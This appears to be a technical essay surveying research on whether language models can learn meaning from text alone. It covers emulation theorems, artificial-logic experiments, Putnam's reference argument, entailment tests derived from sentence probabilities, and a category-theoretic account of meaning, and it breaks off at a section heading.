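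The claim is easier to examine for programming languages, where people agree on what a program means. Suppose a learner sees all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they argue that the code contains no information about how to compute that function.

However, Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from the *unit tests* in GitHub code, in which programmers write down what a piece of code should return for a given input. They add that the learner's developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. One can dispute whether this is grounding, since the tests are text like the rest of the code, and calling it grounding doesn't settle how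 much a learner could get from them.

### Learning from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) answer this mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. A unit test might contain `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3`, which raises an error if x is not 3. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass, so an assertion like this is evidence that two expressions have the same value at that point in the program. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" gives similar evidence in English.

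Merrill and colleagues let the learner ask for assertions instead of waiting to come across them. The notation ⟦e | κ⟧ stands for the denotation of the expression e in the context κ, which is the text before and after it. For any two expressions e and e′ and any context κ, the learner can ask an *oracle*, an imaginary source of correct answers, whether ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧. No real corpus provides this much information, so if the learner fails even with the oracle, the assertions in a corpus would not be enough either.

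To succeed, the learner must *emulate* the semantics, which takes two programs. The first can query the oracle and turns each expression into a representation. The second takes two representations and a context and, without querying the oracle, decides whether the two expressions have the same denotation in that context. It must be right for every context and every pair of expressions that make sense in it. The same two programs must also work for every language in some class, because the learner isn't told in advance which language it will get. The representations need not be the denotations, so an emulator for arithmetic can succeed without connecting the numeral 4 with the number four.

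A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same denotation in every context where it makes sense. In simple arithmetic, 2+6 denotes eight whatever stands next to it. Merrill and colleagues prove that assertions are enough to emulate all such languages. Their first program works like this:

1. Go through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Ask the oracle whether each string has the same denotation as the given expression.
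3. At the first yes, stop and return the string's position in the order.

The search always ends, because it reaches the expression itself if nothing earlier matches. For both 2+2 and 1+3 it stops at 4, so both are assigned the position of 4, while 2+6 is assigned the position of 8. The second program only has to check whether two of these numbers are equal. Under strong transparency, expressions that have the same denotation when they stand alone also have the same denotation in every context. A similar procedure works for entailment, or any other relation between denotations, but it has to store a large table for each expression instead of a number.

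### The hidden constant

Variables make a language non-transparent, since x denotes 2 after `x = 2` and 5 after `x = 5`. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, based on the programming language Python, for which emulation is impossible. Their programs look like this, with any whole number in place of 7:

```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

For each number there is a second program, which ends with `print(True)` instead. M is constant within a language, but no program gives its value. The languages in the family differ only in the value of M, which can be any whole number or infinity. The emulator has to determine whether `leq()` and `True` have the same value in a given program.

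Suppose that M is infinite. The oracle then answers yes to every number the learner asks about. The learner has to stop at some point, say after asking about numbers up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M had been 1,001, so it produces the same representations for both languages. If 5,000 replaces 7, `leq()` is true when M is infinite and false when M is 1,001. The second program receives the same representations either way, so it is wrong about one of the languages. However many questions the learner asks before stopping, the same problem arises with larger numbers.

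The theorem is narrower than it sounds, because Merrill and colleagues allow no mistakes in any of infinitely many programs. They note that if the numbers have an upper limit n, the learner can find what it needs in about log n questions by repeatedly halving the range. An emulator also exists for any single language with computable denotations, even one that isn't strongly transparent, because its designer can build in everything about the language, including M.

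Being able to run the programs would not let a learner determine M either. Running them reveals only whether `leq()` is true for the numbers the learner tries, and the oracle already reveals that. The theorem therefore shows a limit of finite evidence, and it counts against text in particular only if a speaker with access to the world has some other way of knowing M.

Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they expect it to be harder. In their framework, denotations depend only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" would have to refer to the same dog whoever was speaking and wherever they were. They also consider a corpus with many authors, in which two sentences count as equivalent if at least one author considers them equivalent. Suppose Ann thinks both sentences are false. Ben may agree, or he may think the second is true. The sentences count as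 equivalent in both cases because of Ann, so even infinitely many assertions would not reveal Ben's disagreement. Such a corpus resembles text collected from the web, although real text contains other clues, such as how often people say each thing.

### An experiment with an artificial logic

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether real networks could learn a strongly transparent language. They generated formulas from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". The training text was 819.2 million lines such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), each pairing two formulas with the same truth value. T and F never stood alone on either side, so no line directly gave a formula's value. They trained two kinds of model from scratch, each with about 87 million parameters. One predicted the next token, like GPT-2, and the other filled in hidden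 tokens, like RoBERTa.

They then made the language non-transparent by changing what the formulas mean but not the grammar. In the new version, (¬T) makes every T in the formula joined to it denote false, and (¬F) makes every F there denote true. So in ((¬T)∧(T∨F)), the second T denotes false.

Wu and colleagues tested the models in two ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's internal states whether two new formulas had the same value. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to a correct and an incorrect equation, such as a=(T∧T) and a=(T∧F) for a true formula a. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

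| Model | Test | Transparent | Non-transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next token | Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Next token | The model's own probabilities | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Hidden tokens | Simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Hidden tokens | Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Hidden tokens | The model's own probabilities | 95.4% | 50.4% |

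Probes on untrained networks stayed at about 50%, so the probes had not learned logic themselves. The next-token model clearly learned the transparent language and did worse on the one with the changed rule for "not". Some of these averages are unstable, however. The 82.5%, for example, is an average over five probes, one of which scored only about 50%. The drop shows that the second language was harder for these networks to learn, perhaps only because the new rule adds a step to the calculation. It isn't an instance of the impossibility theorem, because anyone can build an emulator by programming the changed rule.

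The probe results also depended on which equalities the training text included. When it included a=b but not a=a, b=b or b=a, the simple probe on the next-token model scored 50.5%. Adding a=a and b=b raised the score to 92.7%, and also adding b=a raised it to 98.8%. People seldom write sentences like "corgis are corgis", so ordinary text may lack evidence that this model needed.

For natural language, Wu and colleagues chose to study *referential opacity*. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although Superman is Clark Kent. They proved that a compositional language with such contexts is not strongly transparent. They then gave two early models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, pairs of sentences. Some pairs were not equivalent, such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space", because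 she may not know that Gagarin was first. Others were equivalent, such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos".

A probe distinguished the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it could have done so just by detecting verbs like "wants". When every sentence contained a clause of each kind, its accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. Both models reached nearly 100% after enough further training on examples, possibly by using another shortcut. These results cover one phenomenon in two small models from the 2010s and are not evidence about the much larger models in use today.

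### Learning "every"

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, claim that language models of any size cannot learn the meaning of "every". They describe possible situations with strings, such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is blue, a₃ is not blue" for a situation with three objects. "Every object is blue" then denotes the set of strings that don't contain "not blue", and entailment is again inclusion between such sets. Since "every" also applies to infinitely many objects, they ask whether a model that has seen only finite strings can identify which infinite strings belong in the set.

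They say that a model has learned the set if, after a finite amount of training, there is a threshold α such that a string's probability, given the hypothesis that every object is blue, is above α exactly when the string belongs to the set. But a model calculates a string's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. If each "is blue" has probability 0.9, ten of them have a probability of about 0.35 and fifty have about 0.005. A long enough string therefore falls below any threshold, even if all its objects are blue.

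Asher and colleagues generalise this using topology. A model can learn a set if a finite opening stretch of each string determines membership, as with "the first three objects are blue", but not if membership depends on the whole infinite string. They apply this limit to words like "always" and "never", and to entailment, whose definition also contains the word "every".

The theorem depends on this definition of learning and one of two further assumptions. The first is that the probabilities of longer and longer strings fall below any threshold. Current systems that generate one token at a time multiply probabilities, so adding tokens never makes a string more probable. But its probability need not approach zero, since a product such as 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … keeps falling but never goes below 0.28. The definition of learning is a bigger problem. Someone testing whether a model understands "every"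 will show it a list and ask whether every object is blue. The probability of the answer "yes" need not fall as the list gets longer, even if the probability of the list does.

The alternative assumption is that the model begins with no preference among hypotheses and learns nothing about unseen objects from those it has seen. After seeing n blue objects, it has no more reason to expect the next m to be all blue than to expect any of the other 2ᵐ − 1 possible outcomes. No such learner, human or machine, could generalise. Trained networks don't seem to be like this, since Wu and colleagues' next-token model correctly evaluated formulas it had never seen. Asher and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but say they don't know what follows from different ones. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that current systems can't learn "every".

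The tests by Asher and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because a model that fails with five objects has some problem other than infinity. RoBERTa-large detected that not everything was blue in two of three lists of three objects, but in none of the lists of five or more. In January 2023, ChatGPT answered that everything on a shirt was blue when the description left out the colour of fifteen hearts. Asher and colleagues call their ChatGPT results anecdotal.

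Text offers another way to learn "every". People reason with the word in writing, and a learner could pick up the rule that "every F is G" and "a is F" together entail "a is G". The rule is finite, but it applies to any number of objects.

### Swapping what words refer to

The philosopher Hilary Putnam devised an argument that applies even to a learner who knows the truth value of every sentence. Imagine a world that contains only a cat, called Nana, and a cherry, called Ruby. The cat sees the cherry. Now swap the two objects throughout the interpretation of the language:

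| Expression | Usual denotation | Swapped denotation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the cat |
| "is a cat" | {the cat} | {the cherry} |
| "is red" | {the cherry} | {the cat} |
| "sees" | {(the cat, the cherry)} | {(the cherry, the cat)} |

"Nana is a cat" is still true, because "Nana" now denotes the cherry and the cherry is in the new set for "is a cat". "Ruby is a cat" is still false, and "Nana sees Ruby" and "Every cat sees something red" are still true. We can rearrange any number of objects this way, and if we adjust every predicate to match, no sentence changes its truth value. We therefore can't determine from the truth values whether "Nana" refers to the cat or the cherry.

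This is a problem for reference but not for entailment. If we make such a swap in every possible world, each sentence is true in the same worlds as before. It therefore denotes the same set of worlds, and ⟦x⟧ ⊆ ⟦y⟧ holds for the same pairs of sentences. For example, "Nana is a cat" entails "Something is a cat" on both interpretations.

Putnam did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, he meant the conclusion to count against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is independent of our theories, so that even an ideal theory could be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks the argument instead refutes the view that our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true. Almost any world with enough things in it makes almost any consistent theory true on some interpretation, so something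 else must constrain reference.

One might say that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replies that this is just more theory. If we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to what causes people to say 'cat'", a swapped interpretation will make it true by also reinterpreting "refers" and "causes". Lewis answers that the constraint is that the word must actually be connected to its referent in this way, not that this sentence must come out true.

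Lewis prefers a constraint on the referents. Some classes reflect real similarities in nature, and others are arbitrary collections. If we reinterpret our words by swapping one cat with one cherry in the actual world, "cat" denotes a class of many cats and a cherry, which is a worse candidate than the class of cats. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of our theory. This doesn't help in the two-object world, where {the cat} and {the cherry} seem equally natural, but it can help in a richer world, where some candidate classes are more natural than others. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism", because it requires classes to be real and some of them to be natural. Putnam found the idea of privileged classes "spooky", while Lewis thought that physics aims to discover them.

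If Lewis is right, a language model's words could have determinate reference, but text alone would not fix it. The naturalness of classes lies outside the text, as do the causal connections to which externalists also appeal. Naturalness doesn't depend on a speaker's contact with the world, so it would help us interpret a model trained only on text as much as it helps us interpret a person. More sentences, even sentences about reference, would not help in the same way.

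### Relations between sentences

Text can therefore settle how sentences relate to each other more readily than what they refer to. Merrill and colleagues' positive theorem doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, because an emulator only has to identify which expressions have the same denotation, not what they denote. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen later proved a positive result about entailment, assuming idealised speakers.

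But entailments don't determine truth conditions. Suppose a learner has learned from text that "John has at least three cats" entails "John has at least two cats", which entails "John has at least one cat". The same pattern holds for Mary and her dogs. If we replace each world in which John has n cats with one in which Mary has n dogs, the sentences about John get different truth conditions, but every entailment between them still holds. Adding more sentences to the language doesn't prevent this, since we can always relabel the worlds for all of them at once.

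Someone deriving a semantics from a model's text should therefore look first for entailment, equivalence and contradiction. She will need something besides the text, such as how English speakers apply the word "cat", to say that w2 is a world in which John has two cats.

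## Extracting entailment from sentence probabilities

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example to show that the order of sentences in a corpus depends partly on what they mean. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to go on with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but "One is orange" is a natural continuation. Two years earlier, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen had tried to make this connection exact by looking for an equation between text probabilities that holds if and only if one sentence entails another. Because a language model estimates such probabilities, the right equation would make it possible to use the model to test for entailment.

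Their framework represents each author's belief state as a possible world w. An author's choice of words depends on w, but a corpus contains only the words, written by many authors with different beliefs. The probability p(z) of a text z is therefore an average over belief states. In their example, a Viking hero remembering his battles is much more likely than someone reviewing a coffee maker to write "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago," but both contribute to the average. They also assume that a sentence has the same denotation wherever it occurs, which sets aside the problems that non-transparent languages raise.

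### Speakers who say anything they believe

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen start with *uniformly truthful* speakers, who are equally likely to say any sentence they believe. In the example of John's cats, let a be "John has at least one cat" and b "John has at least two cats". The marker $ ends the text and counts as true in every world. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to believe that John has zero, one, two or three cats.

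| Speaker's belief | What the speaker may say | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | $ | 1 |
| w1 | a, $ | 1/2 |
| w2 | a, b, $ | 1/3 |
| w3 | a, b, $ | 1/3 |

Write p(ba) for the probability that a text begins with b followed by a. To calculate it, we multiply the two chances in each row and average over the four rows:

- p(bb) = ¼ (0 + 0 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 8/144
- p(ba) = ¼ (0 + 0 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 8/144
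- p(aa) = ¼ (0 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 17/144
- p(ab) = ¼ (0 + 0 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 8/144

After b, these speakers are as likely to say a as to repeat b, so p(bb) = p(ba), and b entails a. After a, they are less likely to say b than to repeat a, because those who believe that John has exactly one cat can't say b. So p(aa) ≠ p(ab), and a does not entail b.

The general theorem is that x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx). If n(w) is the number of sentences true in world w, then p(xx) is the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over all worlds where x is true. p(xy) is the same sum without the worlds where y is false. Every term is positive, so the two sums are equal exactly when y is true in every world where x is true, which is what ⟦x⟧ ⊆ ⟦y⟧ means.

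The proof assumes that every world has a nonzero probability of being the one an author believes is actual, since otherwise a term could be missing without changing the sum. It also assumes a finite number of sentences, because there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many. Finally, it assumes that speakers don't care whether they tell anyone anything new. People do care, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen replaced these speakers with more realistic ones.

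### Gricean speakers

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation try to be informative without saying more than they need to. A *Gricean speaker* is a mathematical version of this idea. The speaker has a listener in mind, who gives each world w a probability ℓ(w) and revises it after each sentence. If the text so far is x, the information that a further sentence y conveys is

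I(y | x; w) = log ℓ(w | xy) − log ℓ(w | x)

where w is what the speaker believes. The information is high if y makes the listener much more confident of w, and zero if the listener learns nothing from it. Each sentence also has a cost c(y), such as its length. The speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y))

so informative sentences are more likely and costly ones less likely. The number α, which is above zero, determines how much information matters to the speaker compared with cost.

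For these speakers, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proposed a different test. According to their second theorem, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The ratio on the right compares repeating y with stopping after y. Neither gives the listener new information, so the ratio depends only on the effort of saying y, which makes repeating less likely than stopping. The ratio on the left compares saying y after x with stopping after x. If x entails y, then y again adds no information, so this ratio depends only on the same effort and the two ratios are equal.

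We can work this out for the cats. Let α be 1, let the cost of a and of b be log 2, and let $ cost nothing, so that cost halves the weight of a and b. Suppose the listener begins with a probability of 1/4 for each world and rules out worlds in which what they hear is false. For a speaker who believes w2, saying a raises the listener's probability for w2 from 1/4 to 1/3, and saying b raises it to 1/2. The weights are 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 for a, 2 × 1/2 = 1 for b, and 1 for $. The speaker therefore says a with probability 1/4, and says b or stops with probability 3/8 each. Doing the same for every belief and every second sentence gives:

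| Does x entail y? | p(xy)/p(x$) | p(yy)/p(y$) | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = b, y = a | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| x = a, y = b | 15/44 ≈ 0.34 | 1/2 | No |

The test is right in both cases, but the second theorem contains a mistake. Its proof reuses the step about sums from the simpler case, where replacing a repetition of x with y can only remove terms. With Gricean speakers, the replacement can also make a term larger, because y may be informative where it is true, so gains for some speakers can cancel losses for others.

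This happens in the cats example if we change only how common each belief is. Suppose that of every 30 speakers, one believes John has no cats, five believe he has one, twelve believe he has two, and twelve believe he has three. Then p(ab) = 1/15 and p(a$) = 2/15, so the ratio on the left is exactly 1/2. The equation holds, but "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen have acknowledged in an erratum that the test can give false positives. Merrill, Wu and colleagues describe these false positives as rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. But here 24 of the 29 speakers who believe a also believe b, so the sentences are far from contradictory. The example assumes a simple listener, but Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen used the same kind in their own simulations.

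If x entails y, the two ratios are still always equal for Gricean speakers, so unequal ratios prove that x does not entail y.

### How much text it would take

These results concern exact probabilities, but a finite corpus gives only frequencies. The error in each estimate must be small relative to the probability itself, because nearly every sentence is so rare that even an estimate of zero would be close in absolute terms. Estimating the probabilities of rare sentences this accurately takes much more text, and sentences become rarer very quickly as they get longer.

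Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate the amount of training data needed by assuming that each additional word makes a sentence about 21 times less likely, a figure based on how well GPT-3 predicts English. Their formula gives about 1,280 × 21^(k+1) training sentences for sentences of k words. That is about 10^10 for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10^17 for ten-word sentences.

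Even these amounts ensure only that, about nine times out of ten, the comparison between the two ratios is off by a factor of no more than e (about 2.7). In the cats example, the ratios for the pair that fails the test, 1/2 and 15/44, differ by a factor of less than 1.5, so an error of that size could hide the difference completely.

A language model may do better than frequencies, because it can generalise to sentences that never occur in its training text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen tested this with an artificial language of seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of three worlds. They generated up to ten million texts from a simulated Gricean speaker with α = 5. Then they compared frequencies with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it, on about 1.1 million pairs of texts. The logarithms of the two ratios were closer together for entailed pairs than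 for other pairs, and the trigram model needed less data to separate the two groups.

They doubted that this would carry over to real language models. The test uses p(yy), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. Developers train a model to predict text well on average, and such repetitions are so rare that a model can get their probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average performance.

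### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024. They turned the equation into a score:

Ê(x, y) = log [p(xy)/p(x$)] − log [p(yy)/p(y$)]

A score of zero means the ratios are equal. Pairs that aren't entailments were expected to score higher, since a speaker who avoids redundancy should prefer a new sentence to an entailed one.

They took the probabilities from the smallest and largest public models in the GPT-2, OPT, Llama-1, Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-2 chat families, which range from 117 million to 70 billion parameters. The sentence pairs came from four large crowdsourced datasets, RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, which range in size from 2,490 to 392,702 pairs. Each pair has a label for whether the first sentence entails the second. They also generated smaller sets from templates, each for one kind of entailment.

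Estimated ratios are almost never equal, so users of the test must decide how far from zero a score may be. Merrill, Wu and colleagues avoided choosing a cut-off by reporting *ROC-AUC*, the percentage chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen entailed pair ahead of a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. Guessing gives 50, and a perfect test gives 100. A result well below 50 is also informative, because reversing the ranking would put it above 50.

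On all four large collections, entailed pairs tended to score higher than the others, the opposite of what the original test predicted, so the test worked only with its sign reversed. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the reversed test did better than chance, though the scores of the two groups overlapped. It also beat a baseline that used only sentence length. Merrill, Wu and colleagues ranked pairs by the length of the first or second sentence, in either direction, and kept the best of the four rankings as the baseline.

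The results on the template sets were mixed:

| Construction | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Sign that works better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | Original |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed | At least one of the crops failed | At least three of the crops failed | Mostly original |
| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed | Some of the crops failed | None of the crops failed | Reversed |
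| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | Reversed |

The quantifier result is less surprising than the others because "None of the crops failed" contradicts the first sentence, and a Gricean speaker would avoid a contradiction even more than a redundant sentence. The large collections contain contradictions too, so Merrill, Wu and colleagues repeated their analyses without them. The overall pattern stayed the same, although the link between a model's quality and its results weakened in some cases.

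On the large collections, models that predicted ordinary web text better also did better on the reversed test, which is one reason to think the test detects something real. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also tracked the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model through its training. Its results improved steadily, with a sharp rise on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI at around one billion tokens.

They also checked whether reversing the sign was just a lucky choice. They trained a small statistical model on labelled pairs to weight the four log-probabilities, without showing it the sentences. On the large collections, the learned weights broadly matched the reversed test, though the weights for p(yy) and p(y$) were smaller than the other two. Networks of this kind readily copy earlier text, so they may overestimate how likely people are to repeat a sentence, and smaller weights would compensate for that.

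The newest of these models date from 2023. No one appears to have published a replication on later models, so it isn't known whether the sign is still reversed or how much the scores have improved. A replication would ideally use models that haven't been fine-tuned, because a model trained on people's preferences no longer simply estimates what human authors write.

### Why people say what they have already implied

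Merrill, Wu and colleagues suspected that the Gricean model of the speaker was at fault, so they measured how often real authors write a sentence that the preceding text entails. They took runs of six sentences from six sources and checked whether the first five entailed the last. They kept the cases that two automatic classifiers both accepted, then removed mistakes by hand.

| Source | Sentences entailed by the previous five |
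|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

For comparison, they estimated how often a Gricean speaker would do this. They assumed that the speaker could always replace the entailed sentence with one of the same length that conveys 10 nats of information (a nat is the unit based on natural logarithms). The entailed sentence then has a probability of at most about 1/exp(10), or 0.005%. The observed rates are about 50 to 400 times as high. The comparison is rough, since it uses an existing figure for the information in English letters and treats all of that information as semantic. But the observed rates are probably too low, because a sentence counted only if both classifiers identified it as entailed. Real authors are clearly more redundant than Gricean speakers.

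About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something already said. One reviewer complained about a lemon in his beer and then pointed out that it was a lemon and not an orange. About 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" at the end of a detailed complaint about them. A Wikipedia article on a fossil reptile ruled out one classification and then stated the one that remained.

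Repetition makes sense if listeners sometimes miss a sentence. Merrill, Wu and colleagues defined a *noise-tolerant* speaker, who allows for this, and adapted the test by repeating x several times before y. A listener is then almost certain to have understood x, so y is again redundant if x entails it. If noise had caused the reversal, the adapted test should have worked with the original sign. It still worked only when reversed, but it was more accurate than before. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the model more tokens to compute with, since padding the text with blank spaces had nearly the same effect.

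They think that summaries and conclusions offer a better explanation. An argument makes its conclusion easier to understand, so the cost of a sentence should depend on what comes before it. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which x reduces the cost of y. For speakers who take this into account, the score becomes

Ê(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where E(x, y) is the score that a Gricean speaker would produce. A sentence often helps to explain what it entails. If this effect is large enough, entailed pairs get higher scores than others, as they do in the experiments.

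The equation doesn't explain much until someone can measure Δ separately, because suitable values of Δ could fit any pattern of scores. Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried to test it by adding an irrelevant sentence to the premise, so that "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo" came before the conclusion "Olivia lives in France". If the longer premise does less to prepare the reader for the conclusion, the score should fall. It did fall for the largest models, but smaller ones gave inconsistent results. They call this weak evidence, and it would also fit the simpler idea that a model assigns a sentence a lower probability when the text before it has partly changed the subject.

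They also suggest why connectives might be an exception. "I saw James or Olivia" mentions someone new, so "I saw James" doesn't prepare a reader for it. This explanation doesn't cover numbers, because "at least one of the crops failed" mentions nothing new.

### What the probabilities can give

The experiments show that a model's sentence probabilities contain information that correlates with entailment, but not that the model represents entailment itself. In the large collections, entailed sentences may share more words or a closer topic with the first sentence than non-entailed sentences do, and a baseline that uses only length doesn't control for this. The templates control for it better but have other regularities. In the passive template, for instance, the entailed sentence always begins with the last name in the previous sentence, so a model that assigns higher probability to recently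 mentioned names would also pass.

The reversed sign is clearly evidence against the expectation that speakers avoid saying what they have already implied. It is less direct evidence against the original equation, which requires only that entailed pairs score zero and allows other pairs to score above or below that. In the cats example with equally common beliefs, "at least one" followed by "at least two" scores about −0.38, below the entailed pair's zero, even though the speaker is perfectly Gricean. The corpus study is therefore better evidence against Gricean speakers than the sign is. It would also hold even if the models systematically misjudged the probabilities, a possibility that Merrill, Wu and colleagues mention. Either way, the derivation doesn't explain why the test works on real text.

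Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen have a more general theorem that doesn't depend on Grice and covers any relation between denotations, including entailment. Text probabilities determine the relation if, whenever two possible semantics for a language disagree about it, speakers would give at least one text a different probability under each. This condition is plausible, and the reversed sign isn't evidence against it. But the theorem doesn't provide the function from probabilities to the relation, which might take too long to compute or not be computable at all. Computing it also requires knowing how speakers would talk under each possible semantics, which the Gricean model of the speaker was meant to supply.

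Even an ideal version of the test would recover entailment only relative to what authors believe. If every author believes that Paris is in France, then no author believes that Olivia lives in Paris but not in France. "Olivia lives in Paris" will therefore seem to entail "Olivia lives in France", although Paris could have been in another country. If every author wrongly believed that all swans are white, "This is a swan" would seem to entail "This is white". The test also does not determine which sentences are true or what their words refer to, because it yields only entailments.

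The method was attractive because it seemed able to recover a semantic relation from unlabelled text. But to apply it to a real model, researchers have to choose a cut-off and a sign, and the sign may differ between connectives and passives. They can make these choices only by looking at pairs whose entailments they already know, so part of the semantics they obtain comes from their own labels.

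## Treating possible continuations as meanings

The entailment test treats a model's probabilities as evidence about sets of possible worlds. Another approach leaves out the worlds and treats the probabilities themselves as meanings, so that a text denotes the pattern of texts that can contain or follow it. A language model then provides the denotations directly, but anyone taking this approach has to show that these denotations can serve at least some of the purposes that truth conditions serve.

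### Texts as objects, probabilities as links

*An Enriched Category Theory of Language* (Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos, 2021) develops this idea with category theory. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, where an arrow from a to b and an arrow from b to c always combine into an arrow from a to c. Here the objects are texts, and an arrow runs from x to y if y contains x. For example, "red" has arrows to "red firetruck" and "bright red ruby", but not to "blue sky".

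As a first approximation, the meaning of "red" could be the set of all texts that contain it. This leaves out the fact that people write "red firetruck" far more often than "red idea". Bradley and colleagues therefore attach to each arrow the probability π(y | x) that x extends to y. Their illustrative values are 0.02 for extending "red" to "red firetruck", 0.00001 for "red idea" and 0 for "blue sky". A category with values attached in this way is *enriched* over those values, which here are the numbers from 0 to 1. Every text must extend to itself with probability 1, and for any texts x, y and z,

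π(y | x) · π(z | y) ≤ π(z | x)

When y contains x and z contains y, the probability that x extends to z is assumed to equal the probability that x extends to y times the probability that y extends to z. If "red" extends to "red firetruck" with probability 0.02, and "red firetruck" extends to "red firetruck siren" with probability 0.1, then "red" extends to "red firetruck siren" with probability 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

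The meaning of x is the function that sends each text c to the probability of extending x to c:

⟦x⟧(c) = π(c | x)

So ⟦red⟧(red firetruck) = 0.02. The function ⟦red⟧ is a *copresheaf*, which here means any function f from texts to numbers between 0 and 1 such that f(c) · π(d | c) ≤ f(d) for all texts c and d. The *Yoneda embedding* maps each text to its function. Bradley and colleagues call the category of texts syntactic, because it records what goes with what, and the category of copresheaves semantic. They connect their proposal with the *use theory* of meaning, which holds that an expression gets its meaning from how people use it.

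Formal semanticists work out the meaning of "red firetruck" from the meanings of "red" and "firetruck". Here "red" gets its meaning from the longer texts that contain it. There is still a rule for longer texts. If y extends x and z extends y, then

⟦y⟧(z) = ⟦x⟧(z) / ⟦x⟧(y)

In the example, 0.002 / 0.02 gives back 0.1. This resembles *dynamic semantics*, in which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the context. But the rule uses only the added word "firetruck", not its meaning ⟦firetruck⟧, so it isn't compositional in the usual sense.

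### "And", "or" and "implies"

The semantic category also contains functions that aren't the meaning of any single text, so meanings can be combined. Suppose there are only two contexts, and neither contains the other. Let f = (0.5, 0.2) and g = (0.4, 0.3) be two meanings, each written as its values in the two contexts.

- "f and g" takes the smaller value in each context, which gives (0.4, 0.2). This is the *product* of f and g.
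- "f or g" takes the larger value in each context, which gives (0.5, 0.3). This is their *coproduct*.

Bradley and colleagues also define versions in which the two meanings have different weights. They suggest that the coproduct of "he" and "she" could serve as the concept of a gender-neutral pronoun.

In each context, f implies g to the degree g/f, or to degree 1 if g is at least as large as f. This gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the first context and 1 in the second. The overall degree is the smaller of the two, 0.8. It is called the *hom object*, the number attached to the arrow from f to g. In the other direction, the values are 1 and 0.2/0.3, so g implies f to an overall degree of 0.67. Bradley and colleagues reserve the word "implication" for the *internal hom*, a function of the context. Its values here are (0.8, 1) for "f implies g" and (1, 0.67) for "g implies f".

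They first explain context-dependent implication without numbers. "Red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". The definition concerns which words occur together, although they say the numerical version "models whether a certain text is true, given that another text is true". If one possible text discusses the red stripe of the French flag and never mentions blue, the implication has degree 0 in that context, even though the flag is partly blue.

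The overall degree is even further from what semanticists call entailment, which is inclusion between sets of worlds. Bradley and colleagues correctly prove that ⟦x⟧ implies ⟦y⟧ to the degree π(x | y). "Red firetruck" therefore implies "red" only to degree 0.02, because "red" can be extended in so many other ways. "John has at least two cats" implies "John has at least one cat" to degree 0, because the first sentence doesn't contain the second as a string. It also follows that no two different texts have the same meaning.

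### Building the category from an actual model

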